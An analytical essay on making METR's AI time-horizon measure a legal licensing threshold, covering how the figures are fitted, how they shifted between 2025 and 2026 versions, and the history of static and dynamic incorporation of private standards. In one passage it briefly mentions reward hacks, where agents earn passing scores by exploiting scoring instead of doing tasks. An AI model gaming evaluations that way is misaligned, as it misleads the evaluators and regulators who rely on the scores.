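# Writing a Private AI Evaluation Method into Law by Reference

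## Time-horizon figures and the two ways a law can refer to them

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as the length of a task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes figures for leading models on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page defines a time horizon as the task duration, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent here is a language model connected to software tools that let it work through a task in many steps. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

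Lawmakers who want to impose duties only on the most capable AI systems need a way to identify them, and a time-horizon threshold in hours looks convenient. METR wrote the method for measuring time horizons and keeps revising it, so a law that names the method has to specify whether it means the method as it stood on a certain date or as METR may later change it. Governments have long faced the same choice with privately written building codes and fire standards.

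### How METR arrives at the figure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases its measurement on how long tasks take people. Its 170 tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human timings and used their own estimates.

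AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. To each agent's record the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are two numbers that the fitting procedure picks for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. Take an agent with an h of two hours and a β of 1. Its predicted chance is two in three on a one-hour task and one in three on a four-hour task.

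The same curve can also be used to calculate horizons at other success rates. A technical note from METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is half an hour for the agent just described. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A statute that used "time horizon" without specifying the percentage would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of about five.

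### What the hours do not mean

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpret METR's graph of these figures. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a system can run unattended for eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

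The hours also don't cover work in general. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR chose self-contained ones that a computer can mark. In other fields METR found similar growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a licensing law aimed at biological weapons or mass persuasion would rely on a number that comes mainly from coding tasks. The hours also reflect the speed of people new to the work, because METR's experts started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups of people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

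The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed at some tasks near its time horizon and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

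Time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. METR's note on limitations gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 an estimate of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, the best estimate would put the model below it, but the model's true time horizon could be above it. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with more long tasks. This narrowed the interval to roughly three to twelve hours, which still includes the threshold. METR also warns that TH1.1 readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

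A legislature choosing a threshold would also want to know that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time a human needs rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

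METR revises the measure because the best systems outgrow its tasks. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the enlarged TH1.1 set nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks left that the strongest systems could not do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended tasks and ones that would take people far longer. Revisions have changed the published figures of models that had not changed, which creates a problem for a law that refers to those figures.

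### Adopting a document by naming it

Incorporation by reference means giving an outside document legal force by naming it in a law instead of reprinting it. The legal scholar Bremer explains in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* that a document incorporated this way into a United States federal regulation counts as if the regulation set it out in full.

The reference can be static or dynamic. Static incorporation adopts one dated edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the lawmaker changes the law. Dynamic incorporation adopts a document as its author revises it, so each revision changes the law automatically. Building codes provide examples of both. Two small Texas towns, Anna and Savoy, adopted the 1994 edition of the Standard Building Code, which a private organisation wrote. A later edition would not bind builders in either town until that town adopted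 it. Baltimore County, Maryland, used dynamic incorporation for generators. A provision of its building code, reproduced in Coglianese's *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, requires them to comply with "the latest editions" of two standards from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. When the association issues a new edition, its rules apply to people who install generators in the county without further action by the county.

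Legislatures borrow in this way because the document already exists and its authors usually know the subject better than officials do. Coglianese, a law professor, says borrowing saves time, money and research, and keeps public rules from contradicting the standards that an industry already follows. It also keeps the law short. The office that publishes federal regulations has informally estimated that the code would be six or seven times as long if it printed everything it incorporates. But making a poor standard compulsory does not improve it, and nobody can learn what the law requires from its text alone. For AI, the case for borrowing looks strong, since building a test like METR's takes thousands of hours of expert labour. However, METR's method is developed differently from most borrowed standards. Federal policy prefers voluntary consensus standards, which are developed through an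 open process with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. METR announced TH1.1 as a change to its own research set-up and did not mention outside comment or appeal.

Two legal objections apply particularly to dynamic references. One comes from the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on a legislature's handing its lawmaking power to others. A lawmaker who adopts a dated edition can read the text first, but one who adopts "the latest edition" approves texts that nobody has written yet and leaves their content to whoever writes them. Jonathan Siegel, a legal scholar whom Bremer quotes, concludes that static incorporation "will always be constitutional", while the dynamic kind "at least poses an issue". Bremer sees less risk where a federal regulation follows a federal statute as amended, because Congress makes the amendments, than where it follows a private organisation's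 standard. Bremer also makes a practical argument, which would hold even if every court allowed the delegation, that somebody in government should review each edition because the next one may not serve the public interest even if the first did.

The other objection is about fair notice, the due-process requirement that people can find out what the law demands before the state penalises them. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1935, a federal agency had tried to enforce regulations that did not exist, and Congress made central publication of federal regulations compulsory the same year. A dated reference gives good notice because anyone can tell which text applied on which day. Under a dynamic reference, the duty can change while the words of the statute stay the same, so a company that reads only the statute may break the law without knowing it. Curing one objection may not cure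 the other. If a legislature made every revision wait ninety days after publication before taking effect, people would have time to read it, but a private organisation would still be writing the rule.

### An invented licensing clause

The provision below is made up. It comes from no statute or bill, and N stands for whatever number a legislature might choose.

> A developer must hold a licence before deploying an AI system whose 50% time horizon exceeds N hours, as measured under:
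>
> Wording A: Time Horizon 1.1 as published on 29 January 2026.
>
> Wording B: METR's current version.

Wording A is a static reference, and wording B is a dynamic one. Suppose N is eight and a developer is about to deploy a system with a seven-hour horizon under TH1.1. METR then revises its method, and the same system's horizon is nine hours under the new version.

Under wording A, the new version has no legal effect. The developer may deploy without a licence, and the January 2026 method still determines who needs one until the legislature amends the clause, even if METR has abandoned that method. Under wording B, the developer needs a licence from the day the new version becomes current, although the system has not changed and the legislature has not voted on anything. A new version could just as easily lower a system's figure from nine hours to seven, so that it no longer needs a licence.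 Wording B also leaves unclear whether systems already in use need a licence. The clause requires one "before deploying", and a developer who lawfully deployed last month will say that the requirement came too late to apply.

On 3 March 2026, about five weeks after the date named in wording A, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the measurements, but it left the version number at 1.1. Read literally, wording A preserves the mistake. Wording B would presumably include the correction, though a lawyer could argue about whether a repair that leaves the version number unchanged creates a new "version". Under wording A, somebody would also have to keep running the old tests on new systems, and if N were 20, for example, a licence would depend on measurements in the range that METR calls unreliable.

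Under wording B, a model may have no current figure. When METR released TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had figures under the first version, partly because some of the older models were no longer available to test. METR also does not promise to cover new models. On its results page, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable systems.

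Timing is a problem for both wordings. The licence is due before deployment, but METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the figure. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR can test an unreleased model if the developer gives it access, so an estimate could still be ready before deployment, but the clause does not require anyone to ask METR for a test or require METR to agree.

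## How METR's figures changed between versions, March 2025 to November 2026

METR published its first time-horizon figures, TH1, in March 2025. In 2026, it replaced tasks and test software in January, corrected its curve fitting in March, warned in May that its longest measurements were unreliable, and introduced much longer tasks in November. The January and March 2026 changes would each have moved a well-known model across a plausible licensing threshold, although the model had not changed.

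### What METR decides before it fits the curve

In a research note from March 2026, METR writes the success curve with logarithms:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the same curve as before in another form, with t for the task's length, h for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-time horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

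At a success rate of 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 90%, the bracket equals one ninth, so an agent with an h of two hours and a β of 1 has a 90% horizon of about 13 minutes.

METR finds h and β for each agent separately, by maximising a weighted sum over all the tasks:

Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

Here S is the share of the agent's attempts at a task that succeeded, p is the curve's prediction for that task, and w is the task's weight. The logarithms penalize confident mistakes heavily. Before weighting, the penalty for a failure is about 2.3 if the curve predicted a 90% chance of success, and about 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on trivially easy tasks can therefore change the fit of the whole curve. The weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family (a group of similar tasks). Each task in a family of 16 has a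 weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts for as much as four unrelated tasks.

A computer can do all of this from a spreadsheet, but people at METR decide what goes into it. They choose the tasks and set the human completion time for each one. For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, according to Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. METR also chooses each agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. According to its results page, METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, then picks a scaffold and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. It sets limits on time and tokens, the units of text a model processes. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacks, which are attempts that earn a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and they may change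 the score.

Two figures with the same version number may come from different procedures. METR's March note gives eight attempts per task as typical, while its results page gives six. METR switched to new test software for Time Horizon 1.1, but it had already run the new tasks on the old software for two older models, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, because their developer was about to withdraw them. A statute that names "Time Horizon 1.1" therefore leaves much of the procedure to METR's judgment in each case.

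### January 2026: new tasks and new test software

TH1.1 had 228 tasks, up from 170 in TH1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, changing the task definition, the human time or both. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new total. METR usually removed or altered a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit it. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

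METR estimated the human times for most of those long tasks. It had measured times for six of the 14 long tasks in TH1 and five of the 31 in TH1.1. The update therefore gave METR more evidence about strong models' performance on long tasks, but weaker evidence about how long those tasks take people.

METR also moved its testing from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework. A legislature that adopts METR's method now also relies on another organisation's software.

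Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars, but several changed substantially. The table lists every model for which METR's January announcement gives both the old and new estimates, in minutes of human time.

| Model | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
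| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |

If the licensing clause had been in force since 2025 with a three-hour threshold and wording B, which refers to METR's current version, a company deploying GPT-5 would have needed a licence only from 29 January 2026. On that day METR's estimate for the model rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Under a static clause that named TH1, GPT-5 would have stayed below the threshold. Three hours lies inside the intervals around both estimates, so neither estimate clearly put the model above or below the threshold.

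Months after the switch, METR's results page labelled TH1.1 as "Current", but its FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, the TH1 value. A developer who relied on the FAQ would have concluded that a clause with a three-hour threshold did not apply.

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time of the best horizons fell from 165 days under TH1 to 131 under TH1.1 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their TH1 figures in both calculations. On the trend since 2023, a legislature that set a threshold two doublings above the best current model would expect a model to cross it in about eleven months under TH1 and in less than nine under TH1.1.

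METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considered the new suite better overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". This is sensible for researchers, who can note the break in the series. But a licensing clause that used the term "50% time horizon" would have referred to a slightly different quantity after 29 January.

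### March 2026: a mistake in the curve fitting

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised ten times the weighted sum above minus β², rather than the sum alone. Statisticians call a term like β² regularisation and use it to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it penalised steep curves, so every agent's curve came out somewhat flatter than the data warranted. METR described this as a mistake and raised the multiplier from ten to 100,000, which left the penalty in the code but with no practical effect.

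A flatter curve lengthens some horizons and shortens others. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show at what length they would mostly fail. If the fitted curve falls too slowly, it reaches 50% at too long a task length and overstates these models' 50% horizons. The mistake tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models, and it lowered 80% horizons for weak and strong models alike. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The correction could therefore have brought more models under a clause based on the 80% horizon and, at the same time, removed some from a clause based on the 50% horizon.

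Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the correction could affect a licence. METR added the model to its results page on 20 February. The blogger akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, gives its horizon from that update as 870 minutes (14.5 hours). After the correction, METR's figure was 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop of 17%, which is in line with the size METR gave for the correction. With a threshold of 12 hours, the model would have needed a licence under wording B for eleven days, then fallen one minute below the threshold. Under wording A, which preserves the mistake, it would still need one.

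That minute matters little given the uncertainty in the estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally, citing how few very long tasks there were and that their human times were often guessed.

GPT-5's figure of 214 minutes under TH1.1 also came from the faulty fit. If the repair had cut it by 16%, it would have fallen below three hours again, but the cut was probably smaller because the mistake affected the strongest models more than those in the middle of the range. Still, a company watching a three-hour threshold in early 2026 would have had to check the figure twice within five weeks.

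### The 16-hour ceiling and models without figures

METR first warned about readings above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. It did not change the version number. METR had already written in its February progress report that the tasks driving the original calculation had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less. TH1.1 doubled the number of longer tasks, but when a model succeeds at most of them, there is little data for estimating its 50% point.

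Because of this ceiling, TH1.1 cannot reliably distinguish a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one, though it can support a finding, within wide error bars, that a model is above eight or twelve hours. A legislature that set its threshold at 24 hours to license only exceptional systems would be relying on a distinction that METR advised against making from May onwards.

METR added eight models to the page between 3 February and 8 May. When Fithian and Nguyen reproduced the plot in October, its last point was still Claude Mythos in May, although companies had kept releasing models. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. To test an openly downloadable model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because most of the tasks are private,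 which also creates legal problems.

Each change of version also leaves some models without a current figure. The January announcement gave TH1 figures but no TH1.1 figures for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others. METR left out some models because they were far from the frontier when they were released and would hardly have affected the trend. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but a model behind the frontier can still exceed a statutory threshold. Grok 4 had a TH1 horizon of 109 minutes. A clause that set a 90-minute threshold and followed the current version would have covered Grok 4 on 28 January, but on 29 January there would have been no current figure to compare with the threshold.

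METR sometimes assesses a model before release without giving the result in hours. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with observations from 23 September. It judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. A regulator might well find such a judgment more informative than a saturated time horizon, but it would not satisfy the example clause, which requires a number.

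### November 2026: much longer tasks

METR responded to the ceiling with its update of 20 November (TH2), which used longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their post that the capabilities it covers "are getting harder to measure". Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

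A work week is around 40 hours, well beyond the point at which TH1.1 stops being reliable. So for the strongest models, nobody can check the new scale against a reliable measurement on the old one. Dividing 40 hours by Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would also be a poor way to measure progress since March, because part of the difference may come from the change in tasks.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's figure for that plot was seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Four months is close to what METR later found for models since 2023. A legislative committee that took "the doubling time" from press coverage could be off by nearly a factor of two even if everyone's arithmetic was correct.

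METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor is surely right as far as measurement is concerned, since much valuable work cannot be checked automatically. But a computer can mark every task in TH1.1 as a success or a failure, while researchers must judge whether a proposed evaluation is useful. If METR counted such tasks towards a time horizon, a licence could depend on the researchers' opinions.

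Fithian and Nguyen had pointed out in October that the relation between human time and difficulty isn't guaranteed to stay the same for tasks longer than 30 hours. Difficulty for AI systems might hardly rise between 30 and 100 hours, or it might rise steeply. A legislature that chose 48 hours because it assumed 48-hour tasks were four times as demanding as 12-hour ones would be guessing.

The November update makes it harder to tell which version is current under Wording B. While METR's results page labelled TH1.1 as "Current", a lawyer could point to the label. But the update is a blog post reporting results from new tasks, and METR might change the results page on another day or continue the older series alongside the new one. The clause depends on which of these events makes a version current, and METR had no reason to decide this when it wrote its web page.

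### How far other reasonable methods move the figures

In addition to revising its figures, METR used its March note to test many other changes that it could have defended making. Researchers normally use such checks to find out whether a conclusion holds under a different analysis. When a statute relies on the figures, the checks also show how much a company's legal position depends on choices about which competent statisticians disagree.

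METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve-fitting method. Some gave every agent's curve the same steepness, some assumed that even the best agent occasionally fails an easy task, and some did not assume a shape for the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were the most sensitive to the choice of method because it was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

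In one experiment in the note, METR counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This only improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% earlier. If a law required a licence for models with horizons above ten hours, a developer could avoid the licence requirement by making its model more reliable on short tasks.

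METR also checked which curves best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and the version with the same steepness for all agents did best. METR currently fits each agent separately, so testing a new model doesn't change older models' figures. If METR adopted the statistically better version, each new model's results would slightly change the curves for all the others, with the odd legal result that one company's release could push a competitor's existing model over a threshold.

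The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, and a developer might have trained on them, deliberately or accidentally. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning optimisation tasks on which it had scored highly. It succeeded every time on one of them, which its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. METR could reasonably have used only private tasks from the start, and under an eight-hour clause the model would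 then not have needed the licence.

The human task times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. To see how much this matters, METR added more random noise to the human times, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks only, the result was 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warned against relying on these numbers and thought the true reduction for the best models might be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

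*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that several people failed before one finished it quickly counts as short. In that analysis, taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by about as much as people differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. A model with an eight-hour horizon might then have a horizon of three and a half hours or 18 hours. It is therefore unclear whether better human times would raise or lower the published figures.

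In the same analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the rate, and only METR has the data to test this. Apart from that possible bias, the growth trend is much more reliable than the number of hours for any one model, which is the figure a licensing clause uses.

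Fithian and Nguyen replaced METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Their first model fits the relation with a flexible curve called a spline. Their second uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, to estimate each task's difficulty for AI systems directly, so tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Both models predicted held-out results better on all twelve measures than the baseline, a version of METR's method that gives every system's curve the same steepness. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincided. This particular change of method would therefore have affected a legal threshold set in hours much less than one set in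 minutes.

### Why corrections are hard to separate from new measures

A law could treat corrections, new tasks and random variation between test runs differently. Most people would want the correction of a clear mistake to take effect at once, because a licence shouldn't depend on a bug. New tasks change what the number measures, so a legislature might want to review them first. Random variation should ideally have no legal effect. The 3 March change was purely a correction, because METR kept the same tasks and test results and changed only the fit.

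In TH1.1, METR corrected errors by removing tasks with faulty scoring and changed the measure by adding 73 tasks. It published a single set of figures that reflected both, along with a move to new software and a new round of test runs. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the tasks and to random noise, with a smaller share due to the software.

Its data on o3, an OpenAI model, show why nobody can divide the total change exactly between the new software and the new tasks. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. Counting the software change first gives a 17% drop from the software, then a 53% rise from the new tasks. Counting the tasks first gives a 23% rise from the tasks, then a 3% rise from the software. Both calculations are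 correct, so officials would have to choose between them if a statute accepted software changes automatically but put new tasks on hold.

It is also hard to tell how much of a change is noise. When METR compared the two software systems on the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, so a threshold of two and a half hours would fall between them. METR found a statistically significant difference in scores for only two of the five models it compared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not one of them, so much of that gap may be due to chance.

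METR's error bars are also too wide to be a good test of changes between TH1 and TH1.1. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The resulting interval describes how far a figure might move with an entirely new set of similar tasks. TH1.1 shares many tasks with TH1, so its figures should have stayed closer to the old ones than the intervals suggest. METR made this point about its doubling time, where the new estimate of 131 days fell just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. A rule that ignored every change within the old error bars would have ignored GPT-5's rise of 55%. Of the seven models with both figures, it would have counted the change only for the November 2023 GPT-4, whose new figure of 3.6 minutes fell just below its old interval.

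## How United States agencies came to adopt only dated editions, 1906 to 2014

Since 1906, federal law has made it a crime to sell drugs that fail the tests in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a collection of drug standards that dates from 1820. A private non-profit, the United States Pharmacopeial Convention, publishes the collection, and the tests required by law change whenever it revises them. Congress can write laws that follow a private standard through its revisions, but a federal agency that adopts one must name a single edition and amend its own rule to adopt the next.

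### A drug law that followed a private book

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated drugs from interstate trade. A drug sold under a name in the Pharmacopeia was adulterated if it differed from the book's standard of strength, quality or purity. Officials had to judge this by the test in the edition "official at the time of" their investigation. The same rules applied to the National Formulary, a similar book from the American Pharmaceutical Association.

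The reference to the time of investigation makes this an early dynamic reference. An inspector who examined a bottle in 1920 had to use the edition in force in 1920, which did not yet exist when Congress passed the Act in 1906. The Act also gave the private publisher more power than wording B of the example clause would give METR, because the Pharmacopeia supplied both the test and the passing mark, while METR would supply only the measurement.

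In 1938 Congress replaced the Act with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act but kept the arrangement, and the present law covers "any supplement" to the book. The 1938 Act added a safeguard for test methods. If officials thought a method inadequate, they had to tell the publisher, and if the publisher did not fix it in a reasonable time, they had to issue their own. The Act gave them no similar power over the limits for strength and purity.

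The delegation problem was already familiar in 1906. Ten years earlier, Ohio had prosecuted a man for selling cochineal, a colouring, that met the Pharmacopeia's 1880 standard but not its 1893 one. The Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's drug law had adopted only the 1880 edition, which was current when the legislature passed it. The court reasoned that otherwise the people who revised the book could create crimes. Courts in Pennsylvania and Maine later read their states' laws in the same way. In the Maine case, a pharmacist was charged with keeping whisky illegally, and the choice of edition mattered because the 1905 edition listed whisky as a drug and a later one did not. The federal Act cannot be read this way because its text refers to future editions.

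According to James Beal, who chaired the Pharmacopeia's trustees, Congress added a "variation clause" to the 1906 Act because of the Ohio ruling. The clause let a manufacturer depart from the book's standard if the label plainly stated the difference. Beal argued in 1935 that revisions therefore never changed anyone's legal duties, since a manufacturer could always choose a different standard. This overstates the clause's effect, because when a new edition raises the required purity, the manufacturer has to change either the product or the label, and doing neither is a crime. But the clause makes a revision much easier to comply with. The example clause has no equivalent, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold can't avoid the licence by putting a notice on the model.

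### Why the arrangement has lasted

There is a strong case that the drug law unconstitutionally delegates legislative power. Under a test the Supreme Court stated in 1928, Congress may leave decisions to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The drug law doesn't tell the Convention which drugs to list or how pure they should be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot veto a new standard, and selling a drug that falls short is punishable by up to a year in prison. Defenders have replied that the law's general aim of protecting the public is guidance enough, but nearly every statute has such an aim, so hardly any delegation could fail the test.

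Courts have mostly avoided the question. In 1911, a federal judge in New York upheld the 1906 Act by comparing it with a law that let the Secretary of War decide whether a bridge obstructed navigation. The comparison is weak because the Secretary applied a standard that Congress had written, whereas the Convention writes the standard itself. In 1975, the FDA argued in a New Jersey court that a home pregnancy test was a drug, partly because of what the Pharmacopeia listed. The court said that this part of the statutory definition "cannot be taken literally". It treated a listing as evidence that something is a drug, but evidence that a company may rebut.

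The most recent of these cases followed a 2012 outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed more than 60 people. Investigators traced it to contaminated injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy, the New England Compounding Center. Its co-founder, Barry Cadden, and other defendants argued that Congress could not let a private organisation define crimes. In 2016, the trial judge agreed that prosecutors must not tell the jury that the Pharmacopeia had the force of law. The case still went ahead because the government said it was prosecuting the defendants for misleading customers about whether they complied with the Pharmacopeia, which is fraud whether or not the standards are law.

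The Convention has also given people little reason to sue. It publishes proposed changes, invites comments and has conflict-of-interest rules for its experts. And after losing several cases, the FDA largely stopped relying on a listing alone to classify something as a drug. These facts help explain why the arrangement has survived, but they do not make it constitutional. A legislature that copied the arrangement for METR would rely on a precedent that judges have tended to avoid endorsing. It would also do so without the Convention's public comment procedures, which METR had no reason to set up for a research project.

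### The rule for federal agencies

The restriction on agencies grew out of their duty to publish regulations in one place, the Federal Register. Some agencies were already incorporating outside documents before any statute explicitly allowed it. Congress authorised the practice in 1966, mainly to save space, in a provision that is now 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1). The provision treats an outside document as published in the Federal Register if the document is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation. People still dispute what the first condition means.

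An agency that skips the approval may have no rule to enforce. Bremer cites a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court held that a document the Environmental Protection Agency had meant to incorporate was not a valid part of its regulations. The agency had neither published the document in the Federal Register nor followed the procedure for incorporating it.

The Director issued the first procedures in 1967, and they are now part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1 CFR part 51). They did not work well at first. Agencies did not have to file copies of what they incorporated until 1973, so before then the government had no complete set of the documents that were supposed to be law. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979) describes a second problem. Many regulations still named old editions, while the agencies that had written those regulations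 enforced newer ones.

Some agencies were using dynamic incorporation in practice, although their published rules were static. Anyone who looked up the edition named in the Code would have prepared for the wrong requirements. In response, the Director withdrew approval from every incorporated document in the Code, in stages from July 1980 to April 1981, and agencies that wanted to keep a document in force had to apply again.

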